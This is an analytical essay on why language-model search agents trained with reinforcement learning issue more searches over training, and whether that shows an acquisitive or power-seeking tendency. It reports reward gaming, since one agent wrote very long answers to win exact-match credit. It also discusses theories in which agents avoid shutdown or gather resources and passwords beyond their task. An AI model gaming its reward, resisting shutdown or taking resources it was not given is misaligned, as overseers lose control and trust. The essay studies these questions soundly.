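# Growth in search queries and tool calls when research agents are trained with reinforcement learning on live search

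## How search agents are trained, and what is being counted

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, calling a search engine or web browser, and reading the results until it gives an answer. Developers first built such agents with hand-written prompts or with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example trajectories. Since early 2025 many have turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the result as an agent that decides for itself when to search, how to word the query and how to use the evidence.

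In the simplest version of this training, the score depends only on the final answer, so searching is neither rewarded nor penalized directly. Yet the number of searches often climbs. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded only correct answers in *Search-R1*, and their model called the search engine more often as training went on. *SAAS* (2026) reports that search count and answer quality rose together in a first stage of training, before its reward included any term about searching. The model could be learning a good way to answer hard questions, or a broader tendency to gather more than the task needs.

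### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final answer. Jin and colleagues print one in which the question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a perfume named Curious was born. The prompt instructs the model to reason first and then, if it lacks knowledge, to write a query between two special markers. The model writes that it needs to identify the singer, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". Generation stops at the closing marker, and software outside the model extracts the query, runs it, and pastes the retrieved passages into the text. The model then continues from there. The passage names Britney Spears, so the model searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi.

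After the second search, the text already contains the answer, but the model searches a third time, for the location of McComb, before answering "McComb, Mississippi". Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. The scorer returns 1 because the answer matches the stored one, and it would have returned 1 for the same answer after two searches.

The loop stops when the model answers or reaches the turn limit, the largest number of tool-using steps a rollout may contain. The Search-R1 prompt includes the line "You can search as many times as you want", but the software allows only four actions. In the published algorithm, the answer counts as an action, so a successful rollout holds at most three searches, the number used in the perfume example. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, allow ten tool calls, meaning uses of an external tool, such as a search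 or a request to open a page. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, allow 128 turns and argue that limits of ten or fewer prevent an agent from exploring the longer search paths that complex questions need.

The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also limits how long a rollout can run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that an agent without memory management can overflow the window within ten iterations, while discarding unneeded documents extends a rollout to more than fifty.

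### The score

A training score that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. Jin and colleagues use exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise. A gentler rule is the F1 score, which measures word overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

Here *IN* is the number of words that the answer and the reference share, *PN* the number of words in the answer and *RN* the number in the reference. For the perfume question, "McComb" alone scores 2/3, while the full sentence "Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi" scores 4/9, because the extra words lower the score. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 for that reason. When its model was trained with exact match, it began to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. A strict string match would give such answers no credit, so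 the matching was presumably looser than that. Zheng and colleagues also use F1, with a score of −1 for a badly formatted rollout.

Word overlap is a poor way to score long answers, so developers use a second language model to judge them. *VideoSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to research questions about videos, lists the judge as one source of noise in its reward curves.

Some search agents are trained with rewards that depend on the steps they take. Moonshot AI multiplies the reward for step *i* of a correct rollout of *T* steps by γ^(T−i), with γ between 0 and 1, so the early steps of a short rollout earn more than those of a long one. VideoSearcher subtracts points for excessive or duplicate searches. *Harness-1* (2026) instead gives weight to recall over the whole trajectory, which rewards the agent for relevant documents it encounters. More searching would therefore be unsurprising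 under the Harness-1 reward, but under the Moonshot reward its benefits would have to outweigh the discount.

A pure outcome reward still encourages searching indirectly, because developers choose questions that the model is more likely to answer correctly if it searches. Zheng and colleagues had the untrained model answer each candidate question ten times without search, and discarded the question if any response contained the right answer. Three quarters of the 80,000 questions they kept are multi-hop, meaning the answer combines facts from several documents. Gao and colleagues dropped questions that an earlier trained model could solve with one search turn or fewer. Moonshot AI wrote tasks that are infeasible, or much slower, without tools.

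### From score to update

Many of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model produces a group of *G* rollouts for the same question, and the method compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

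The result, *A*, is the advantage. When a rollout scores above the group average, *A* is positive and the update makes the tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote in it more likely. When a rollout scores below the average, *A* is negative and the update makes those tokens less likely. The method clips each update to keep it small and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

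Zheng and colleagues use sixteen rollouts per question. If four are correct under exact match, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If all sixteen rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

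With an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. In a rollout like the perfume one, GRPO would therefore reinforce the redundant third query as strongly as the two that found the answer. It can separate them only by comparing many rollouts, if those with an extra search score no better than those without. *OR Else* (2026) also notes that the developers of Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, found a bias in the standard objective that can favour longer responses.

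GRPO is common but far from universal. Jin and colleagues mostly use an older method, PPO, which trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward. Sun and colleagues mainly use the simpler REINFORCE, as does Moonshot AI. All three methods raise the probability of what the model did in rollouts that scored well.

Much of the text in a rollout comes from the search engine, and the model should not be rewarded or penalized for text it didn't generate. Developers therefore exclude retrieved tokens from the loss calculation, which is called loss masking. The update then applies to what the model generated: its reasoning, its decisions to search, the wording of its queries and its answer. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without masking. The average exact-match score across seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without.

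Reinforcement learning usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent, goes through two SFT stages first, and Harness-1 also starts with SFT. SFT teaches the model to format tool calls and, because it works by imitation, also sets how much the model searches when reinforcement learning begins. *ReSearch* (2025) is an exception that uses GRPO with no supervised reasoning data, and Jin and colleagues also start some runs from a base model without instruction training. The starting point changes what a rising search count means. A base model's count of valid searches may rise simply because the model is learning to write queries that the software can parse, whereas the count for a model that has already imitated long trajectories has more room to fall.

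### Where the search results come from

Jin and colleagues train on fixed-corpus search. Their search engine returns three passages from an offline 2018 copy of Wikipedia that does not change during training.

Simulated search replaces the engine with a language model or with stored results. Sun and colleagues tell a second model that it is the Google search engine, give it the query, the question and the true answer, and have it write five documents of about thirty words each. Changing one word of that prompt, from "useful" to "noisy", makes the documents unhelpful. The share of noisy documents rises along an exponential curve during training. With the default setting, after a fraction *x* of the training steps, the share has made (4^x − 1)/3 of its total increase, so a third of the increase comes in the first half of training and two thirds in the second. An agent that searches more towards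 the end of such a run may simply be compensating for worse results.

Live search queries the real web through a commercial search engine. The agent of Zheng and colleagues receives ten results per search, each with a title, an address and a snippet, and can then have a separate agent read a page segment by segment. Training this way is difficult because one step can send about 4,096 requests at once, while providers cap the number per second and websites block crawlers or return junk. Zheng and colleagues retry failed calls and cache results, so a query repeated within a set period, such as seven days, returns stored results instead of live ones. Sun and colleagues say a training run may need hundreds of thousands of search requests, and they built their simulator largely to avoid that cost.

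### Searches, turns, calls and pages

Researchers measure the growth in different ways. Jin and colleagues plot valid searches. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts only unique queries, which rise to more than six per question with its own method and decline with two rival methods. That decline doesn't necessarily mean fewer searches, because the agents may be repeating more queries. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) counts a search whenever the agent writes one between the right markers, even if no passages come back.

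Papers also define "turn" differently. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) counts each tool call as a turn, so a turn limit is also a limit on tool calls. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a turn is one exchange between user and agent, which can contain many messages and tool calls. Whether tool use grows during training can depend on the unit counted. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, reports that tool calls per step rose from about 1 to between 1.4 and 1.9 during reinforcement learning, while trajectories became 33–45% shorter. If length there means steps, total calls per rollout ended somewhere between roughly a quarter below and a quarter above their starting level.

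Even for a single system, the figures vary widely depending on what is counted. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, the company's research agent averages 23 reasoning steps, 74 search keywords and 206 web addresses per task, and cites about 26 sources in its report. The number of addresses found can also exceed the number of pages opened, because one search can return ten addresses and the agent may open none of them.

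The papers also report different statistics. Zheng and colleagues give separate averages for questions of different difficulty. The headline figure from Gao and colleagues, tool calls "exceeding 100 turns", describes the longest rollouts rather than typical ones. QuarkMedSearch averages only over correctly answered questions. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), rollouts with fewer tool calls were generally more accurate, and those with more than 40 succeeded only 17.5% of the time, so leaving out failures excludes many of the longest rollouts. An average over correct answers can also rise simply because the agent starts to solve harder questions, which adds their longer rollouts to the sample.

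The roughly two search turns per question in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), the six unique queries and the hundred-odd tool calls therefore can't be used to rank these agents by how much they search. It is safer to compare the beginning and end of one training run, counting the same thing under the same turn limit.

### Instrumental convergence and three readings of the growth

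The worry that such growth might reflect a general tendency rests on an argument that predates search agents. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Stephen Omohundro used microeconomics to argue that a system efficiently pursuing almost any goal would also have reason to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. He expected these drives to appear unless something explicitly counteracted them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses that nobody has to program them in, because they follow from the assumption that the system acts rationally towards its goal. Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the example of an agent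 whose only goal is to compute digits of π but which could still use more hardware. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition as such aims. He does not list gathering information separately, though it plausibly serves several of them.

The most benign explanation for a search agent's rising counts is that it has learned to search more as a task strategy, because searching raises the chance of a correct answer on these tasks. A policy of checking may catch enough errors elsewhere to justify the third perfume query, even if that query looks wasteful in isolation. If this explanation is right, the agent should search less when the extra searches stop helping.

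An agent with a search habit searches by default, even when searching does not help. GRPO gives equal credit to every query in a successful rollout, which is one way such a habit could form. The habit wastes money and time, but it is not evidence of how the agent would treat passwords, disk space or permissions.

An acquisitive tendency is a disposition to gather information, access or resources beyond what the task needs, one that persists without reward and extends to other tools and tasks. The definition has to include both persistence and spread. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of how training on human feedback can amplify biases, uses a looser notion of "resource acquisition" that covers an AI which "collaboratively requests additional information, data, or resources" to improve an interaction. A search agent would come close to meeting that looser standard with its first query,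 before training had changed its behaviour.

A rising count in a single run fits any of these readings, or a mixture of them. The same agent could search strategically on a question that takes four hops and out of habit on one it could have answered from memory.

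## What theory predicts about search under an outcome reward

Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of question from memory 20% of the time. One search raises its chance of a correct answer to 50%, a second to 65% and a third to 68%, while a fourth adds nothing. This hypothetical example shows how the number of searches can rise during training even if the model has no inherent tendency to search.

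If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of answering correctly, minus any penalty the developers set for searching.

| Searches | Search is free | Each search costs 0.05 | Each search costs 0.20 | Useless engine, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | **0.30** | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.65 | **0.55** | 0.25 | 0.20 |
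| 3 | **0.68** | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | **0.68** | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

When searches carry no penalty, three earn more reward than fewer would. A model that goes from one search per question to three during training triples its search count and raises its accuracy from 50% to 68%. A fourth search would not change the reward, so an outcome reward does not discourage it. That fourth search would be over-search, which means searching when the model already knows the answer or continuing after it has found enough evidence.

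A penalty for each search changes the best number of searches because another search is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than the penalty. The four searches raise that chance by 0.30, 0.15, 0.03 and 0. A penalty of 0.001 is therefore enough to make three searches better than four. Two searches are best if the penalty is between 0.03 and 0.15, and one is best if it is between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, the model should answer from memory. A discount on long rollouts, like the one Moonshot AI uses, has much the same effect. If every extra step multiplies the reward for the first step by 0.95, the expected reward for that step is 0.587 with two searches and 0.583 with three.

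If the engine is useless, the model has no reason to search. It also has no reason not to, unless searching costs something.

The success rates can change during training. A model that words its queries badly or can't find the relevant fact in a page gains little from searching, so its success rate stays near 0.20 however often it searches. As it learns to read results, additional searches start to raise its success rate. Its search count could then rise late in training, alongside accuracy, even though the questions and the search engine stay the same.

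### One group, one update

GRPO uses a sample of rollouts rather than computing these expected values. Suppose a group has twenty rollouts, four at each search count from zero to four. At the success rates above, the expected numbers of correct answers are 0.8, 2, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so this example assumes the actual numbers are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3.

Twelve of the twenty rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has −1.22. The advantages sum to −2.86 for the four rollouts with no searches, −0.82 for those with one search, and +1.22 for each of the groups with two, three and four searches.

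This calculation has no term for searching, but the rollouts with more searches were right more often, so the update reinforces their queries along with their answers. A simplified policy that only picks a number of searches, from zero to four, might start with all five numbers equally likely. One gradient step of size 1, averaged over the group, cuts the probability of not searching from 20% to 17.3% and that of a single search to 19.1%. The probabilities of two, three and four searches each rise to 21.2%, and the average number of searches rises from 2.00 to 2.10.

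If training continues for long enough, the expected updates leave only rollouts with three or four searches. This policy gave those two counts the same probability at the start and they earn the same reward, so it would end up split evenly between them, averaging 3.5 searches, half a search more than the questions need. If a policy started with a preference for four, that preference would grow, because the policy would sample and reinforce four-search rollouts more often while they still beat the average reward. A model that learned to imitate long trajectories in supervised fine-tuning could keep its surplus searches for this reason.

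With a useless engine, every rollout has a 20% chance of success, but in a group like this one the four-search rollouts would by luck get more right answers than the no-search rollouts about 32% of the time, and fewer just as often. Over many groups these effects should roughly cancel, so the number of searches may go up and down but should not rise steadily. If it did rise steadily with an engine known to be useless, something else would have to be the cause, such as the bias towards longer responses that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove.

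### Good's theorem

The success rates in the example never fall as the number of searches goes up. A theorem guarantees this for an ideal reasoner. The statistician I. J. Good showed in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

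An agent has to choose among several acts, which for a search agent are the possible answers. It is unsure which of several hypotheses *H* is true, and act *j* has utility *u*<sub>ij</sub> if hypothesis *i* is true. If the agent chooses now, it picks the act with the highest expected utility:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

It could instead make a free observation with possible results *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and so on, update its probabilities, and then choose:

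$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

An agent that chooses now must pick one act for every possible result, whereas an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result. The two expected values differ only in whether the maximum is taken after averaging over the results or before. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*: if every US state gets the tax regime that maximizes its own residents' income, total income is at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country.

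Searching doesn't improve a model's chance of being right if its best answer is the same whatever the search returns. Suppose a model assigns answer X a 60% chance of being right and answer Y a 40% chance. If it answers X without searching, it is right 60% of the time. If it can find a page that names the right answer 80% of the time, it should follow the page, and it is then right 80% of the time. If the page is right only 55% of the time, X is still more likely even when the page names Y, so the model should answer X either way and its success rate stays at 60%.

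Ahmed and Salow spell out the theorem's demanding assumptions. Looking must not use up money, time or any other resource, or mean giving up other opportunities. It must not affect the events that success depends on. The agent must update by conditionalization, meaning that it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule on exactly what it has learned, and it must then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Even then, looking is better only in expectation, since a tip can still be wrong.

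Some of this holds for search agents. Looking up where Britney Spears was born, for example, doesn't change the answer. An outcome reward also gives no credit for ignorance, which rules out one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader who would rather not know who the villain is before starting a crime novel.

An outcome reward does not penalize queries, but each result takes up room in the model's limited context window, and each search uses up a turn. In the worked example, a fourth search under Jin and colleagues' limit of four actions would leave no action for answering and cut the expected reward from 0.68 to zero.

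Conditionalization is an even less realistic assumption. If a model always accepts the answer on the page that is right 55% of the time, searching lowers its success rate from 60% to 55%. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to forgetfulness and to errors like this one, such as taking a signal at face value. An agent that discards documents to make room in its context window is forgetful in this sense.

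In Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample, even a careful agent can do worse by looking. A person can glance at an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of sixty directions, but can judge the direction only to within one position. Two bets are on offer, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, two of which are even, so the person bets on even and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the person bets on odd and loses. The person would have done better not to look and not to bet. Looking hurts here because the possible observations overlap, whereas Good's proof treats them as mutually exclusive. Schwarz thinks the answers one might learn are never mutually exclusive in realistic cases. It is hard to say how often this affects a search agent, but crowded contexts and misleading pages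 seem likely to matter much more.

When the assumptions fail, more searching can lower the chance of success. If a fourth search in the worked example crowded out useful material and lowered the chance of success to 0.60, three searches would be best even with no penalty for searching, and training would discourage the fourth.

Good's proof holds for any utilities, so free information is useful to an agent with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information among proposed convergent instrumental goals, alongside resources and keeping one's options open. An agent that wants only correct answers would also seek information, so a rising search count is weak evidence that the agent has any broader goal.

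### The case for concern

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the best-known formal argument that agents with many different goals would seek power. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

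$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from *s* under the reward function *R*. The formula averages over many reward functions. It subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

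Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state for good, so its power is 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states is better has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

To derive a claim about behaviour, Turner and colleagues shuffle a reward function so that the same rewards go to different states. Suppose that one action leads to a copy of all the options another action offers, and perhaps more. Under some conditions on which states the agent can reach in other ways, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. A related result implies that agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited time tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as being shut down. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning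 rewards to the game's states make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, because dying leaves the player with one state instead of thousands.

Answering ends a search agent's rollout, while searching continues it, so a loose reading of these results would predict that the agent will delay answering and keep searching.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, raise a similar concern based on how models learn, without assuming that the agent is optimal. Their rule of thumb is that a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could keep reinforcing resource acquisition until it became a goal in itself. They cite a toy environment in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys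 during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys, even though it could no longer use most of them.

Search training can also reward different policies almost equally. Zheng and colleagues trained only on questions that the untrained model had failed to answer without searching. On such questions, a policy of searching when a fact is missing would earn nearly the same reward as a policy of always searching. So would a policy of gathering whatever is available, if the search engine is the only means of gathering. These policies would behave differently only in situations that the training questions leave out. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to break many such accidental correlations, though not all of them.

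This seems to me the stronger of the two arguments for search agents, because it doesn't assume random goals. But it shows only that an acquisitive tendency could arise. Collecting keys is also closer to a search habit than to a general appetite for resources, since nobody tested whether the agent would collect anything else.

### Random goals and the goal of answering correctly

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments, while agents in real tasks often cannot observe the full state and trained models are rarely optimal. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its results cover a broad class of decision-making procedures that can be directed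 at different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

Even with the extension, the results still describe what happens across many shuffled goals, whereas a given agent has particular goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He prefers helping. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffled preferences that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Developers likewise train a search agent on a reward for correct answers, never on a randomly shuffled version that rewards opening the eleventh search result.

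Thorstad also argues that the results depend on how one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there over staying in the world. A sophisticated agent would presumably see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, but in that case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The same problem arises with search agents, because answering could count as one final state or as millions, one for every string of words the model might submit. On the larger count, answering offers more options than searching further.

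Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent goal. He models goals as random utility functions over final outcomes and concludes that the claim has some truth. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options, so in many situations we can't use the idea to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. He expects the idea to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a search agent answering a trivia question with ten tool calls does not have.

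These objections weaken the formal argument more than they weaken Ngo and colleagues' argument. A developer knows which reward the model received, but can't tell from that alone which goal the model learned.

### Rollouts end

A model could not raise its reward by gathering information for future questions, because it loses the pages it has opened when a rollout ends, and the next attempt starts from a fresh prompt. Ngo and colleagues concede a related point about a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, which benefits from survival only until it has the coffee. They are concerned with goals of much broader scope, which they think could emerge when a model generalizes beyond its training.

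In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models whose rewards come from automatic checks, such as matching a reference answer or passing a test. Each check concerns a single task, and training methods often limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. They suggest that this training may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning that passes the checks, and may create less pressure towards open-ended power-seeking than reinforcement learning does in broader settings.

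Because each rollout is short-lived, an agent has no incentive to hoard material. However, the model's weights carry over from one rollout to the next, so repeated reinforcement could still produce a disposition to gather it. If developers trained an agent with a memory that lasted across tasks, material it collected for one question could help with another, which would give it an incentive to hoard.

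### Different goals, different means

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Thorstad would find money helpful for many of his goals but would not rob a bank to get it, because he has other values. Similarly, Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that becoming a billionaire would help him but would take time he would rather spend on other things. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would only delay the delivery.

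Gallow then tests the convergence thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random. He proves that in a one-off decision, those desires are as likely to favour any act A over another act B as to favour B over A. He finds some biases when there are more options or later choices to consider. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that lead to more choices, and, in many decisions, towards keeping its current desires. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources, and he judges the thesis "mostly false".

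The bias towards more choices matters most for search. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes and random desires, each prize is equally likely to be the favourite, so the agent should wait on the first day about four times in five. Any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, but four of the five begin with waiting. Gallow's result about pairs of acts therefore doesn't by itself refute convergence, because most of the plans that could be best can share a first step even when the odds between them are equal.

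Choosing between answering and searching again has the same structure, but the prizes are not random. Only the correct answer is rewarded, so once the model has it, searching again can't gain anything. Gallow also shows that a bias toward further choices is different from self-preservation. An agent with this bias could choose to play Russian roulette if surviving a round brought another round of choices and declining ended the game safely.

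Philosophers also disagree about what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of this. In the worked example, a rollout with four searches is much more likely to succeed than one with none, but no more likely than one with three, so whether the four searches promote a correct answer depends on which rollout they are compared with. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on the standard list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

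### Telling the readings apart

The philosophical arguments do not establish whether a given search agent has learned a task strategy, a search habit or an acquisitive tendency, but each should lead to different behavior when conditions change.

A trained agent that meets a useless search engine for the first time cannot know that it is useless, so even a purely strategic agent would try a few queries before giving up. Training an agent with a useless engine from the start would test whether the number of queries grows at all. A simulator like Sun and colleagues' could provide such an engine by writing only unhelpful documents. If the reward does not penalize searches, some drift in the number of queries is expected under any explanation.

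If an agent searches less once the reward penalizes each search, that alone wouldn't show whether it had been searching out of habit, an acquisitive tendency or strategy, because reinforcement learning can change all three. It would help to know whether the agent's use of unpenalized tools also changes, and whether it first drops the searches that add least to its accuracy.

An acquisitive agent should take a resource that has nothing to do with its task, such as spare disk space or a password to an unrelated account, while an agent acting from strategy or habit should leave it. A single case would prove little, since a model might mistake the resource for something useful. A fair test would need many tasks and a clear statement that the resource doesn't help.

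| Situation | Learned task strategy | Search habit | Acquisitive tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search is useless | Tries a little, then stops; no steady growth in training | A finished agent keeps searching at about its usual rate | Keeps searching and looks for other sources |
| The answer is already known | Answers at once, or after a check that improves accuracy | Searches anyway | Searches anyway and goes on gathering after confirming the answer |
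| Search has a price | Drops the searches that add less than they cost | Cuts back gradually as training weakens the habit | Cuts back on priced searches and gathers more by unpriced means |
| The tool changes | Uses the new tool as far as it improves answers | Carries over weakly, mainly to similar tools | Gathers with the new tool too, beyond what the task needs |
| A resource irrelevant to the task is on offer | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it, even without a reward |

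## Training curves with fixed-corpus and simulated search

Search agents can learn to search more without internet access. Most of the evidence comes from agents that search a stored copy of Wikipedia, and some comes from agents that get search results written by another language model. These runs are easier to interpret than runs on the live web because nothing outside the developers' control changes during training. The agent can also acquire little besides more text.

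### Three runs on copies of Wikipedia

Jin and colleagues counted valid searches while training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, and HotpotQA, a multi-hop one. The count rose slightly over about 200 training steps. The plot's vertical axis runs from 1.4 to 2.0 searches per rollout, so the increase was at most 0.6 searches, or 43%. The turn limit allowed up to three searches per rollout.

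*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to eight searches during training and chose harder questions. A follow-up, *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), compared finished agents on multi-hop questions. Depending on the test set, R1-Searcher averaged 2.17 to 2.61 searches per question, and Search-R1 averaged 3.12 to 3.71. These Search-R1 figures can't serve as the end of Jin and colleagues' training curve. They exceed the three searches that a successful training rollout could contain, so the follow-up presumably used a looser limit, and it also used a different copy of Wikipedia. Still, the comparison suggests that a higher limit during training doesn't by itself make an agent search more.

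*ReSearch* covers four models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters and with or without instruction training, and the number of searches grows throughout. (Gao and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed corpus, but their longest rollouts came from the live web.)

| | Jin and colleagues | Song and colleagues | *ReSearch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B |
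| Corpus | 2018 Wikipedia | 2019 Wikipedia | 2018 Wikipedia |
| Training questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| Reward | Exact match | Searching at least once, then F1 | F1, or 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format |
| Limit | 4 actions, including the answer | 8 searches | None stated |
| Length of training | 500 steps | 350 questions, then 8,148 | 19,938 questions, twice (about 156 steps) |
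| Searches per rollout | Rise, within the range 1.4 to 2.0 | 2.17 to 2.61 in finished agents | Rise throughout |

In ReSearch, the reward rises sharply for the first 20 steps and then gradually, while the models keep adding searches. Many of the later searches therefore came with small gains. This pattern could come from a learned task strategy, since an outcome reward favours even searches that help only slightly, or from a search habit.

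Some of the added searches correct earlier ones. In one ReSearch rollout, from the training of the 32-billion-parameter model, the model has to find who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The first search returns a different Martín Ramírez, who died in 1963. The model writes that it made a mistake and searches again with "political party" added to the name. It then decides that the party is Mexico's Labor Party, although the excerpts printed in the paper don't mention Pech, and a third search gives it the right winner. The answer depended on the second search, unlike the third search in the perfume example, even if the model was lucky in how it read the results.

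### The drop at the start

Response length can fall early in training even while the agent is learning to search. In Jin and colleagues' run, responses got much shorter over the first 100 steps, as the base model stopped writing filler, and the reward rose only slightly. After that, response length and reward rose together. Jin and colleagues count retrieved passages as part of the response, so some of the later growth is text from Wikipedia. ReSearch leaves those passages out and its responses still generally get longer, so its models also wrote more themselves. Responses from its 32-billion-parameter models got shorter for the first 20 steps and began to lengthen again after about step 60. ReSearch suggests this is because larger models know more and so begin by writing long answers from memory.

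Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model simulating the search engine. The number of turns at first dropped sharply while the reward rose slowly, then both rose sharply and levelled off. They attribute the drop to the model soon learning to avoid redundant turns, which it had taken because it had not yet learned how to call the search engine.

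The algorithm that Jin and colleagues published shows how this can happen. If the model writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again, but the failed attempt still counts as an action. A model that gets the markers wrong three times and then answers has taken four turns without searching once. Sun and colleagues use almost the same prompt. If their software handles errors the same way, the number of turns can fall while the number of valid searches, which excludes failed attempts, rises.

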